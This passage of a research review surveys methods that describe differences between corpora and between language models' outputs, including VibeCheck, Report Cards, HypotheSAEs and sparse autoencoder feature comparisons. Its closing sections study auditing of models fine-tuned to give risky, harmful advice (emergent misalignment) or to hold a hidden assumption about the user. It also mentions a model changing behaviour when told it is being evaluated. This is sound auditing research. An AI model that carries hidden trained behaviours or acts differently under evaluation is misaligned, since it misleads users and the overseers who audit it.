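Answers on a sliding scale make this worse. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of the question "does this bird have a gray breast". A person would answer 0 for a bird with a blue breast, but a similarity score might be 0.2, which gives the predictor information that the concept's name does not mention. They also note that earlier systems for describing differences between datasets are in effect concept bottlenecks with a single concept.

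Their own method, BC-LLM, looks for about five concepts together. It starts with a set that a language model suggests, then removes one concept at a time and looks for a replacement. Feng and colleagues considered two simple ways to get replacements and rejected both. If the language model proposes concepts without seeing the data, most of them are irrelevant. If it reads all the data and the method always accepts its proposal, nothing corrects its mistakes. BC-LLM therefore shows the language model a summary of a random half of the data, $S$, and tests the proposal on the other half, $S^c$. In the simplest version, it accepts a new concept set $\check{c}$ in place of the old set $c$ with probability

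$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,\check{c},X)}{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,c,X)},\;1\right\}$$

where $y$ stands for the labels and $X$ for the inputs. If the new set gives the held-out labels a higher probability, the method always accepts it. If the logarithm of that probability falls by 2, it accepts with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. These occasional steps backwards help the search to escape from a set that no single replacement can improve.

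The method outputs a collection of concept sets, and the share of sets that contain a concept indicates the method's certainty about it. For patients with heart failure, "history of drug use" had a share of 0.76 and "substance dependence" 0.06. Paraphrases therefore appear as competing versions of one finding rather than as separate findings. In one experiment, the method listed many versions of a concept about smoking, and the data were not enough to distinguish them.

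That experiment used hospital notes, with a made-up outcome that depended on five concepts, such as whether the note implies that the patient is retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five correct concepts. It also recovered the concepts better than the alternatives. One alternative adds concepts by showing the language model a few examples that the current model gets wrong, and it can't revise concepts it has already added.

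The results on real data were more modest. In predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital, BC-LLM raised the AUC of an existing model from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated the relevance of its concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, against 2.1 or less for the other methods. Its accuracy averaged 68.0% on 37 tasks of telling bird species apart, compared with 64.0% for a language model that proposed concepts once, though the intervals overlapped.

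BC-LLM also needs fewer calls than checking a long list of concepts. With $n$ texts, $K$ concepts and $T$ rounds, its number of calls grows with $nTK$, while checking a fixed list of $W$ concepts takes about $nW$ calls. For 1,000 texts, five concepts and five rounds, BC-LLM makes about 25,000 calls, compared with 500,000 for a list of 500 concepts.

According to *ClinStructor* (2025), Text Bottleneck Models, a 2023 method that adds concepts from the examples with the highest loss, had only been tried on simple tasks with about 250 examples. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the cost of making several GPT-4 calls for each text. *ClinStructor* extracts all its features in one step, so it makes fewer calls but cannot revise the features.

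### Successors in 2026

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses a procedure close to the 2024 one. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes yes-or-no features and checks them on each text, and a logistic regression predicts the label from them. The classifier's performance and the importance of each feature then guide the next generation of proposals. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) has a language model write small programs that extract features from text, so extraction needs no further model calls. These programs can count or search with little compute, but they would probably struggle with a predicate like "is sarcastic".

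Other papers have tried to reduce redundancy. For image classifiers, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes near-synonyms and long concepts. It also removes concepts too similar to the name of a class, since "looks like a cat" doesn't explain what distinguishes the class "cat". Together, these filters cut the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17 on one standard dataset. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds its list gradually, adding concepts only for the inputs with the highest error. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the model it was explaining, with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods.

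*Agentic Clustering* (2026) addresses texts that fit no cluster. Two of its seven test datasets include a class for such texts, which make up 18% of one dataset and 35% of the other, so a method can get credit for leaving a text unassigned. By that standard, GoalEx's 66% coverage might not be a weakness.

These methods all depend on a good list of candidates. Concept lists from language models can be effective when they match the task (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026). Zhong and colleagues and Feng and colleagues improve the list by proposing new predicates for whatever the current ones miss, but a difference that the proposer never describes cannot enter the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts because these learn their features from the data before anyone names them.

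## 2024 and 2025: comparing the outputs of two language models

The statistical models of 2024 could describe the questions on which people preferred Llama-3-70B's answer to Claude 3 Opus's, but not how the answers differed. To describe those differences, a researcher can give two language models the same prompts and treat their answers as corpora A and B, so that each text in A is paired with a text in B that responds to the same prompt.

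In the airline example, A might mention refunds more often than B only because more of A's passengers had cancelled flights. When both models answer the same prompts, the topic can't explain a difference between their answers, so the difference reflects a trait of a model, such as a habit of adding jokes.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose half of the prompts are how-to questions, which model A answers with a list 90% of the time and model B 80% of the time. The other half are casual chat, where A uses a list 10% of the time and B never does. Overall, A uses lists in 50% of its answers and B in 40%, a validity of 0.10. The standard error of the validity would be 0.044 if each model answered its own random set of 250 prompts, but 0.026 if both answered the same 250, because the mix of prompts would then be the same for both.

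The trait still holds only for prompts like those in the prompt bank, and each answer is only one of many the model could have given. One researcher told Reif and colleagues that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another.

### Reading answers side by side

Most people compare models by reading their outputs. The researchers in those interviews usually did this in notebooks or plain text files, and often sampled five to ten answers to get a sense of the range. Before an API let programs send the prompts, one researcher had her husband and a graduate student type prompts into ChatGPT hundreds of times to find rare behaviours.

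*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that makes this reading easier. It shows the prompts and both models' answers in a table, next to charts that summarise automatic ratings of which answer is better. The charts show the kinds of prompt on which each model is rated higher, the reasons behind the ratings, and the word sequences that distinguish the two models' answers. The paper reports that more than 400 people used the tool in its first three months, for over 1,000 comparisons.

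*What's the Difference?* (2025) stays closer to word counts. Its method, Spotlight, uses data mining to find sets of tokens that differ systematically between two sets of outputs. A person then has to interpret the tokens and write the description, as Monroe and colleagues did with their lists of partisan words.

### How VibeCheck finds and tests traits

VibeCheck uses language models for both steps. Dunlap and colleagues call a trait a "vibe" and define it as an axis with a low and a high end, such as tone, from formal to friendly. The judge models compare two answers on the axis, as the 2022 verifier compared pairs of texts.

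GPT-4o proposes axes after reading prompts with both models' answers, usually 20 prompts per round in batches of five. The system groups similar axes by their embeddings, and GPT-4o merges them into a list of about ten. Its instructions exclude axes that combine several ideas and vague ones such as "content quality".

Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, then compare the answers to every prompt on every axis. A judge's score is 1 if A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal or the axis does not apply. Each judge compares the answers in both orders, and its score is 0 if its choice changes with the order. The system averages their scores and rounds halves away from zero. The result is 1 if one judge chooses A and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they choose opposite answers.

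The separability score of an axis $\nu$ is its average over the set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{sep}(\nu)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\nu(p,o_A^p,o_B^p)$$

where $o_A^p$ and $o_B^p$ are the two models' answers to prompt $p$. For a trait that is simply present or absent, this equals the validity. If only A's answer has the trait on 30% of prompts and only B's has it on 20%, both numbers are 0.10, since the prompts where both or neither have it cancel out.

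VibeCheck drops an axis if the two judges' scores have a kappa below 0.2 or if the axis's separability is below 0.05, presumably in absolute value. Both filters are lenient. For example, if each judge scores 30% of pairs as 1, 40% as 0 and 30% as −1, they would agree on 34% of pairs by chance, and agreeing on about 47% is enough for a kappa of 0.2. Both judges are language models, so a high kappa doesn't show that people would agree with them.

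The separability filter is not a significance test either. Suppose two models do not differ on an axis, and the judges see a difference between the two answers on 55% of pairs. With 346 prompts, the size of VibeCheck's training set for science and technical questions, the score would still be above 0.05 or below −0.05 about one time in five. The paper reports p-values for how much each trait contributes to its predictions, but the filters don't use them.

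A logistic regression then uses the remaining scores to predict which model wrote which answer. The proposer gets the pairs that the regression misclassifies, along with the existing axes, and looks for differences that the axes do not cover. Zhong and colleagues similarly fitted each new predicate to what the others left unexplained. In VibeCheck, new axes did little to reduce the errors after three to five rounds.

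Most calls to language models are for judging. One round with ten axes, 839 prompts, two judges and two orders takes 33,560 comparisons.

### What VibeCheck found about Llama 3

When Meta released Llama-3-70B in April 2024, it ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4 often did better on standard tests. Dunlap and colleagues examined whether the style of its answers could explain this ranking. They took conversations in which people had voted between an answer from Llama and one from either GPT-4 or Claude, and set aside half for testing.

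Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, with more examples and more bold or italic text. They commented less on ethics and engaged more readily with sensitive subjects. They also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models' answers did. The judges' kappa for the use of personal pronouns was only 0.32, compared with 0.62 for humour, so a word count is better evidence for this trait than the judges' ratings. Voters tended to prefer answers with humour, formatting and less discussion of ethics, which could explain some of Llama's popularity.

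To check whether the search was worthwhile, Dunlap and colleagues also had GPT-4o list ten common ways models differ, such as formality and conciseness, without seeing any of the answers. They scored these axes the same way. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the model and the preferred answer were correctly identified using each list. The last column, calculated from the paper's win rates, shows how often one would pick the preferred answer by always choosing the model that wins more often.

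| Answers compared | Model, VibeCheck | Model, fixed list | Preference, VibeCheck | Preference, fixed list | Preference, always the more popular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all | 80.3 | 72.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 50 |
| Chatbot Arena, science and technical | 68.7 | 65.9 | 57.3 | 58.4 | 56 |
| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 77.2 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 57 |
| News summaries (Command X, TNLG v2) | 71.3 | – | 61.4 | – | 71 |
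| Maths solutions (GPT-4o, Llama-3-405B) | 97.1 | – | 72.8 | – | 76 |
| Image captions (GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 99.1 | – | 89.0 | – | 80 |

VibeCheck was clearly better than the fixed list at identifying the model on the full Arena data. This advantage depended on the repeated rounds, since its accuracy after one round was 68.7%. On the two subsets, which have about 350 and 280 test pairs, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

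VibeCheck had no such lead in predicting preferences. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as 61%, but the results table gives 59.3% for VibeCheck and 61.1% for the fixed list, a difference within the range of chance. On science and technical questions, both did little better than always choosing Llama's rival. The search therefore found traits specific to Llama, but a generic list predicted people's votes about as well.

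In the last three comparisons, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, chose the preferred answers. For summaries and maths, predictions based on the traits matched these choices less often than always picking the more popular model would have. The traits improved on that baseline only for captions.

The traits are still informative as descriptions. In the maths comparison, Dunlap and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved, so correctness could not explain the preference for GPT-4o. Llama-3-405B put its steps under headings and explained each one at length, even for simple arithmetic, and this over-explanation correlated with losing. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the step-by-step axis (kappa of 0.90).

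### A check against 200 human readers

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's traits with differences that people had noticed. In an earlier study, 200 annotators each read 100 to 200 questions with answers from both people and GPT-3.5, and the researchers summarised the differences in ten findings. VibeCheck, run on the same kind of data, matched eight of them, including that GPT-3.5 was more formal and showed less emotion, and that people cited more sources. Three of VibeCheck's ten traits matched the same finding, that GPT's answers are longer and more detailed.

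Eight matches out of ten give a recall of 0.80 if the annotators' list is taken as the truth, but two of the matches are loose. The paper pairs "GPT includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the finding that GPT refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge, although a model can include a disclaimer and still answer. It also pairs GPT's caution in giving advice with the finding that it shows less bias and harmful information. Without these two matches, recall would be 0.60.

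VibeCheck missed that GPT may fabricate facts and that GPT sticks to the literal question, while people infer hidden meanings and move on to related subjects. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that it missed these findings because its proposer is itself a GPT model and both concern weaknesses of GPT.

One of VibeCheck's axes for this comparison gives some support for this. It runs from focusing strictly on the topic to providing "additional irrelevant context and discussion". That is close to the second missing finding, but the annotators took these digressions as a sign that people understood the question more broadly, whereas the proposer labeled them irrelevant. The judges had a similar weakness in another comparison. When asked which of two answers about a parabola was more accurate, GPT-4o-mini chose Llama's wrong answer over GPT-4's correct one.

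There is a simpler explanation for why the proposer missed fabrication, though. An invented fact usually looks like a real one, so a reader with only the two answers has to know the truth or look it up. The proposer couldn't look anything up, and its instructions asked for axes that a person could judge easily. A model from another company might have missed fabrication for the same reasons. Dunlap and colleagues did not try a different proposer, which would have tested their explanation directly.

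### Report Cards: describing one model at a time

In *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a language model first summarises one model's answers on a subject without comparing them with another model's. The comparison comes later, as a test of the summary. For example, a card for Llama-3-8B on high-school mathematics included the observation that the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts".

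Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cards from 40 questions and answers, in batches of eight. After each batch it drafted a new summary and added it to the card, or merged the two if the card would become too long. Summaries written from all the answers at once tended to be too general, and those written in batches scored better on most of the subjects where Yang and colleagues compared the two methods.

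Yang and colleagues judged the cards on three qualities. One is specificity, which means that a card fits its own model and not others. To measure it, they gave another language model, the guesser, two cards and two models' answers to the same three questions, and had it match the cards to the answers. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. They compared this method with giving the guesser a few example answers instead of cards, and with a fixed rule that assigns the better set of answers to the model that is stronger overall.

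| Subject | Stronger model does better | Cards | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (high school) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Physics (high school) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Biology (high school) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Agreeing to become less helpful or honest | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Preferring rewards now to rewards later | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

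On the school and college subjects, the cards were at most 0.03 better than the constant rule. The rule has an advantage because it uses the correct answers, but the small gap suggests that the guesser relied mostly on which model is better, not on the particular strengths and weaknesses on the card.

Example answers did much better on the last two subjects because some models use characteristic phrases such as "As an AI language model". The cards did best when Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the option each model had chosen. They wanted the cards to describe abilities, so style was a distraction, whereas VibeCheck would count a characteristic phrase as a finding.

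Accuracy depends heavily on the guesser. In a smaller experiment with five models, accuracy on high-school mathematics was 0.84 with Llama-3.1-405B as guesser and 0.49 with Llama-3-8B. A low specificity score can therefore mean that the card is poor or that the guesser is weak.

The second quality, faithfulness, is how well the cards reflect the models' abilities. Yang and colleagues rated 17 models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. In one set of ratings, a model won if it answered a question correctly and its opponent did not. In the other, a language model read two cards and chose the better model. The $R^2$ between the two sets, which is 1 when one predicts the other perfectly, was higher for cards than for example answers or for the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. Using cards took two comparisons per pair of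 models instead of 120.

This measure checks only overall rankings, so a card that listed the wrong weaknesses could still score well if it made strong models sound strong and weak ones sound weak. Similarly, in Pope and colleagues' 2026 experiments on side effects, descriptions that missed the planted trait still separated the two models.

To assess interpretability, 18 volunteers gave 230 ratings of the cards' relevance, informativeness and clarity, with averages above 4 out of 5. The volunteers read only the passages that a language model had picked as relevant to the question, which probably raised the relevance scores. Ratings by a language model agreed only weakly with the volunteers' ratings, with a kappa of at most 0.23.

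*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for much narrower differences in ability. It compares how well two models predict existing text and finds features on which one model does better, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements.

### From answers to full logs

VibeCheck's proposer reads only about 60 prompts over three rounds, so it is likely to miss rare traits, as the image systems did. Later tools avoid this by having a language model read everything. They also had to handle agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps and can produce logs of tens of thousands of tokens per task.

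*StringSight*, an open-source tool that Dunlap helped to develop, has a language model list the notable behaviours in each response or log, such as "uses technical jargon". It then groups similar behaviours by their embeddings, counts how often each group occurs for each model, and tests the differences for significance. It can also compare two models' answers side by side and list the differences.

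StringSight reads every log, so it should catch rarer behaviours, but its counts don't measure validity. VibeCheck's judges check every pair for a given trait, whereas StringSight counts a behaviour only if the model reading the log listed it. A behaviour equally common in two models could therefore look rarer in the one whose logs contain more striking things. StringSight's documentation describes significance tests, which cannot correct for this, and gives no results on planted differences.

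*LLM-driven feature discovery* describes a similar method, which calls a language model once per prompt to list features of the text and then clusters the features. The model reads 100 random features from each cluster and writes a label of about five words. The researchers thought of the method as a sparse autoencoder that needs no access to a model's internals. They later noticed that it resembles the 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues, but without the several rounds of optimisation.

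*CLEAR* (2025) uses a language model to critique each response, then condenses the critiques into a list of recurring problems. It is therefore better suited to finding out why a system fails than how two systems differ.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) addresses failures that developers did not anticipate, including rare but dangerous ones. In their system, several agents propose hypotheses about a set of logs, test them across the set, and link each finding to the logs that support it. This is the same proposer and verifier approach, except that the agents can keep revising their hypotheses as they read.

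Logs can also show that a difference between two models' scores has little to do with the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the open-source tool Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs, warns that agents may fail a test because of bugs or refusals that hide their true abilities. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* gives an example from InterCode, a benchmark relevant to cyber risk, where a tool called Docent found that GPT-4o had tried to use software packages missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%. This increase supports Docent's description more strongly than agreement between two judges would, because it came from acting on the description.

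## 2025 and 2026: sparse autoencoder features against direct prompting

A proposer can only describe what it reads, and having a language model read every text takes at least one call per text. Several methods from 2025 instead find candidate differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns thousands of features from text independently of any particular comparison. They then count which features are active more often on A's texts than on B's, and a language model only has to name the few that differ most.

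A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that takes a list of numbers representing a text, such as an embedding or a language model's internal activations, and learns to rebuild that list from a few active features. A corpus may involve thousands of concepts, but each text involves only a few, so a network limited to a few active features per text tends to learn features that each match one concept, such as protests or cats.

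### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used this idea to find what predicts a target variable, such as the number of clicks on a headline. For a corpus pair, the target can be 1 for texts from A and 0 for texts from B. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps.

The first step trains the autoencoder. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding $e$ of 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder computes

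$$z=\text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat{e}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one value for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to make the rebuilt embedding $\hat{e}$ as close as possible to $e$. About a thousand features are enough, because they only have to cover one dataset.

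The second step selects features with the same L1-penalised regression that produces short lists of words, but with feature activations as inputs instead of word counts. This step adjusts the penalty until the number of remaining features equals the number of hypotheses the user wants.

In the third step, GPT-4o names each selected feature. It reads ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, then states a concept that the first ten share and the others lack. It does this three times, and the method keeps the label that best lets a cheaper model separate 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones. For example, GPT-4o gave the label "mentions being surprised or shocked" to a feature learned from news headlines that was strongly active on a headline ending "What They Found Was A Big Surprise".

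The method selects features by their numbers but reports sentences, so it only works if a sentence predicts the target about as well as the feature it names. Movva and colleagues proved a bound on the gap. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the description is true of it, and $Y$ be the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the description is

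$$S(\hat{Z})=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\hat{Z}=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\hat{Z}=0]\,\right|$$

and that of the feature, $S(Z)$, has the same form. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z})-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

In this formula, precision is how often the feature is active when the description is true, and recall is how often the description is true when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts and has a separation score of 0.40. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the description's score is at least 0.40 − 0.05/0.9 = 0.34. If they are both 0.70, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.07, so the bound is only useful for very accurate labels. In the experiments, more accurate labels also predicted the target better, which is better practical support than the bound.

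The separation score can rank a rare predicate above a common one that has the same validity. If the corpora are the same size, a predicate true of 15% of A and none of B scores 0.54, while one true of 95% of A and 80% of B scores 0.34.

### Counting significant findings

Movva and colleagues ran HypotheSAEs on three real datasets. The first has pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy tested on its readers, and the question is which headline in each pair got more clicks. The second has speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, labelled by party, and the third has Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings.

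They compared it with three other methods, each of which also produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The first, listed as NLParam, was the 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples and then revise them using the examples they get wrong. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters embeddings.

GPT-4o-mini checked every hypothesis on held-out texts, and a regression then predicted the target from all 20 hypotheses at once. A hypothesis counted as a finding if its coefficient had a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 / 20).

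| Method | Headlines | Congress | Yelp | Total, out of 60 | Time and cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 905 minutes, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 575 minutes, $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs costs little to run because one pass through the autoencoder gives every feature's value for a text, and the language model checks only the labels of the selected features. NLParam and HypoGeniC check candidates on every training text, so each was limited to 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs used all 114,000 training speeches.

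The regression is meant to discount repetition, since a paraphrase should add nothing to a hypothesis already in the model, but it did not fully succeed. Six of the 15 Yelp findings are about bad service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management", so a person would count far fewer than 15 distinct findings. As with the redundant predicates of the 2024 method, small differences in the verifier's answers probably keep them all in.

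A statistically significant difference can also be very small. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" counts as a Republican finding despite a separation score of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.50. Another three of the seven Republican findings concern procedure, such as the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" and the scheduling of Senate votes. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, so these findings probably reflect which party was running the chamber's business, which makes them spurious for someone studying ideology.

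The selection step is a natural place to deal with this, because any statistical model can select the features. Xu and colleagues include the researcher's covariates in that model, so it selects features that add predictive power beyond the covariates. In the Congress data, a covariate could record whether the speaker held a leadership post.

The findings about headlines have firmer support, because Upworthy showed each reader one version of a headline at random. Differences in clicks therefore come from the wording, although two versions usually differ in more than one way. Headlines that mentioned surprise tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer. An earlier study of the same data used a language model to find five hypotheses, which together predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised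 this to 0.70.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the method could recover known answers. They labelled Wikipedia articles 1 if they belonged to any of five topics and 0 otherwise, and the method had to recover the five topics from that label alone. It averaged an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.15 for both NLParam and HypoGeniC. It identified articles about episodes of The Simpsons almost exactly. For roads in the north-eastern United States it returned "is about a New York State Route", which is too narrow. For Atlantic tropical cyclones it returned "is about hurricanes or tropical storms", which the grading model rated as equivalent, but the F1 was only 0.52 because the description includes storms in other oceans.

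### One set of features for any text

HypotheSAEs trains a new autoencoder for each dataset, while the toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses one that the company Goodfire had already trained on a million chatbot conversations. A "reader" model, Llama-3.3-70B, processes each text, and the autoencoder converts the activations in the model's 50th layer into values for 65,536 features. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the texts.

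The autoencoder gives each feature a value on each token. The toolkit takes each feature's highest value across a text, so a feature counts as present if it is active on any token. It then subtracts the share of B's texts that have the feature from the share of A's, which amounts to validity with the feature in place of a verifier. When comparing one model with several others, it subtracts the highest share among the others.

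The toolkit keeps up to 200 features with a difference above 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels each feature using ten texts that activate it and ten that don't, then condenses the labels into at most ten descriptions. A judge model then checks each description against every text.

The researchers first tested the features on known differences. GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, and the researchers graded the five features that differed most between the rewritten and original answers. The average surface similarity to the true tones was 0.80. For the casual tone, one of these features was about informal speech. For the imaginative tone, one was about groups gathering to share stories, and it scored 0. On film descriptions sorted by genre, the score was 0.75.

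They then compared the answers of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models on 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. When a riddle described a carton of eggs and then asked about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned before the question. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash used structured thinking 19 points more often on coding problems when told in a system prompt that it was being evaluated. The comparison answers had no system prompt, so some of the change may come from having one at all.

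The toolkit's descriptions had larger verified differences on average than those of two methods that prompted a language model directly, and it used between an eighth and a half as many tokens. In both prompting methods, which resemble VibeCheck, a model lists the differences between answers to the same prompt, then summarises or clusters the lists. Much of the saving comes from computing the features of a model's answers only once, while a prompting method has to read the answers again for each new comparison.

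Sparse autoencoder features also helped find rare patterns. The researchers hid ten generated texts that shared two properties, such as being in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, then looked for properties that tended to occur together. The features revealed the pairing. A language model reading all 1,000 texts found it only some of the time, and its answer changed with the order of the texts.

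Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features have labels. The paper suggests that this is because Goodfire removed many harmful ones, which would limit searches for dangerous behaviour. Features are also subject to absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on texts about dogs, which would make animals look rarer than they are. Concepts that were rare in the chatbot conversations used to train the autoencoder may have no feature at all.

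### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders had a poor reputation in 2025 because they had failed to beat simpler methods in two large evaluations. In one, which used 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used autoencoder features did no better than one that used the language model's activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using the features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave research on the technique lower priority.

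Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern known concepts, which someone had named before the test began. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it rebuilds, so it has no natural advantage with known concepts. They see its advantage in finding unknown concepts, where the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be ordinary. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

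Their second argument is that feature errors matter less in this setting, because once a feature has suggested "mentions being surprised", a language model can check the phrase on every headline without using the feature's values. This only covers false positives, though. If a feature fails to activate on relevant texts, the selection step may miss it, and no later check will recover the concept.

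Some of the support isn't independent, because the same five researchers wrote the HypotheSAEs paper. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that autoencoders may still prove useful for known concepts. Their distinction makes sense of the negative results, but it doesn't show that features find unknown differences better than well-designed prompting.

### Both methods on the same prompts

Kempf and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with direct prompting. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had two models answer each one. They kept 500 more prompts for testing.

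In the prompting method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. The method replaces the models' names with a placeholder before clustering, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. Gemini summarises each cluster as one description, which the method attributes to the model originally named in most of the cluster's entries. If that model was named in less than 65% of the entries, the method drops the cluster.

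The feature method follows the toolkit, with two main changes. The reader model receives the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. The method also produces 40 descriptions instead of 10.

A judge then reads the two answers to each held-out prompt and decides which one fits a description better, without knowing which model the description is supposed to fit. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge picks the expected model, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. For $n$ prompts, frequency and accuracy are

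$$f=\frac{\#\{J\neq 0\}}{n},\qquad \text{acc}=\frac{\#\{J=1\}}{\#\{J\neq 0\}}$$

Frequency is how often the judge sees a difference in the described behaviour, and accuracy is how often that difference points to the right model. The usual single score is the average of $J$, which is how VibeCheck computes separability. It equals

$$f\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)$$

This score is 0.05 for a description with a frequency of 5% and an accuracy of 100%, and also for one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 52.5%. Over 1,000 prompts, the first applies to 50 and is right every time. The second applies to all 1,000 and is right 525 times, which random guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time, so it may not describe a real difference.

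### A model trained to give risky advice

The first comparison was between Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table shows some descriptions of the fine-tuned copy, with the combined score calculated from the other two scores.

| Method | Description (shortened) | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
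|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Prompting | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Prompting | invents facts and details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Features | gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Features | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 |

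The first description is the clearest statement of what the training did, yet it has the lowest combined score, and VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05 would have removed it. Its frequency is low mainly because few people in WildChat ask for advice that could go badly wrong. The feature method's version applies five times as often, probably because its looser wording also covers advice that is merely unusual.

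Only the prompting method found that the retrained copy gave shorter answers, although they averaged 68 tokens against 496. The way the feature method counts may explain this. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, whichever model wrote the text. It would then appear in about 39% of the 496-token answers and 7% of the 68-token ones. A difference in length would therefore look like many small differences in content, with no feature that represents length itself.

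### A hidden assumption and a new release

The second, harder comparison used a copy of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but both found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers (97.3% accuracy) and repetitive text (94.1%).

Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the assumption appeared in answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?". A model then rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. For each of these 57 prompts, they sampled 200 answers from each model. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, and the original did so slightly more often than the retrained copy. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no clear difference between the models.

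The judge was also inconsistent. It treated "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer about packing for Morocco and as neutral advice in another. But the main problem was that the behaviour hardly occurred on this prompt bank, and a better judge would not have solved that. Questions about clothes and personal safety might have revealed the behaviour, but only someone who already suspected something about gender would have chosen them.

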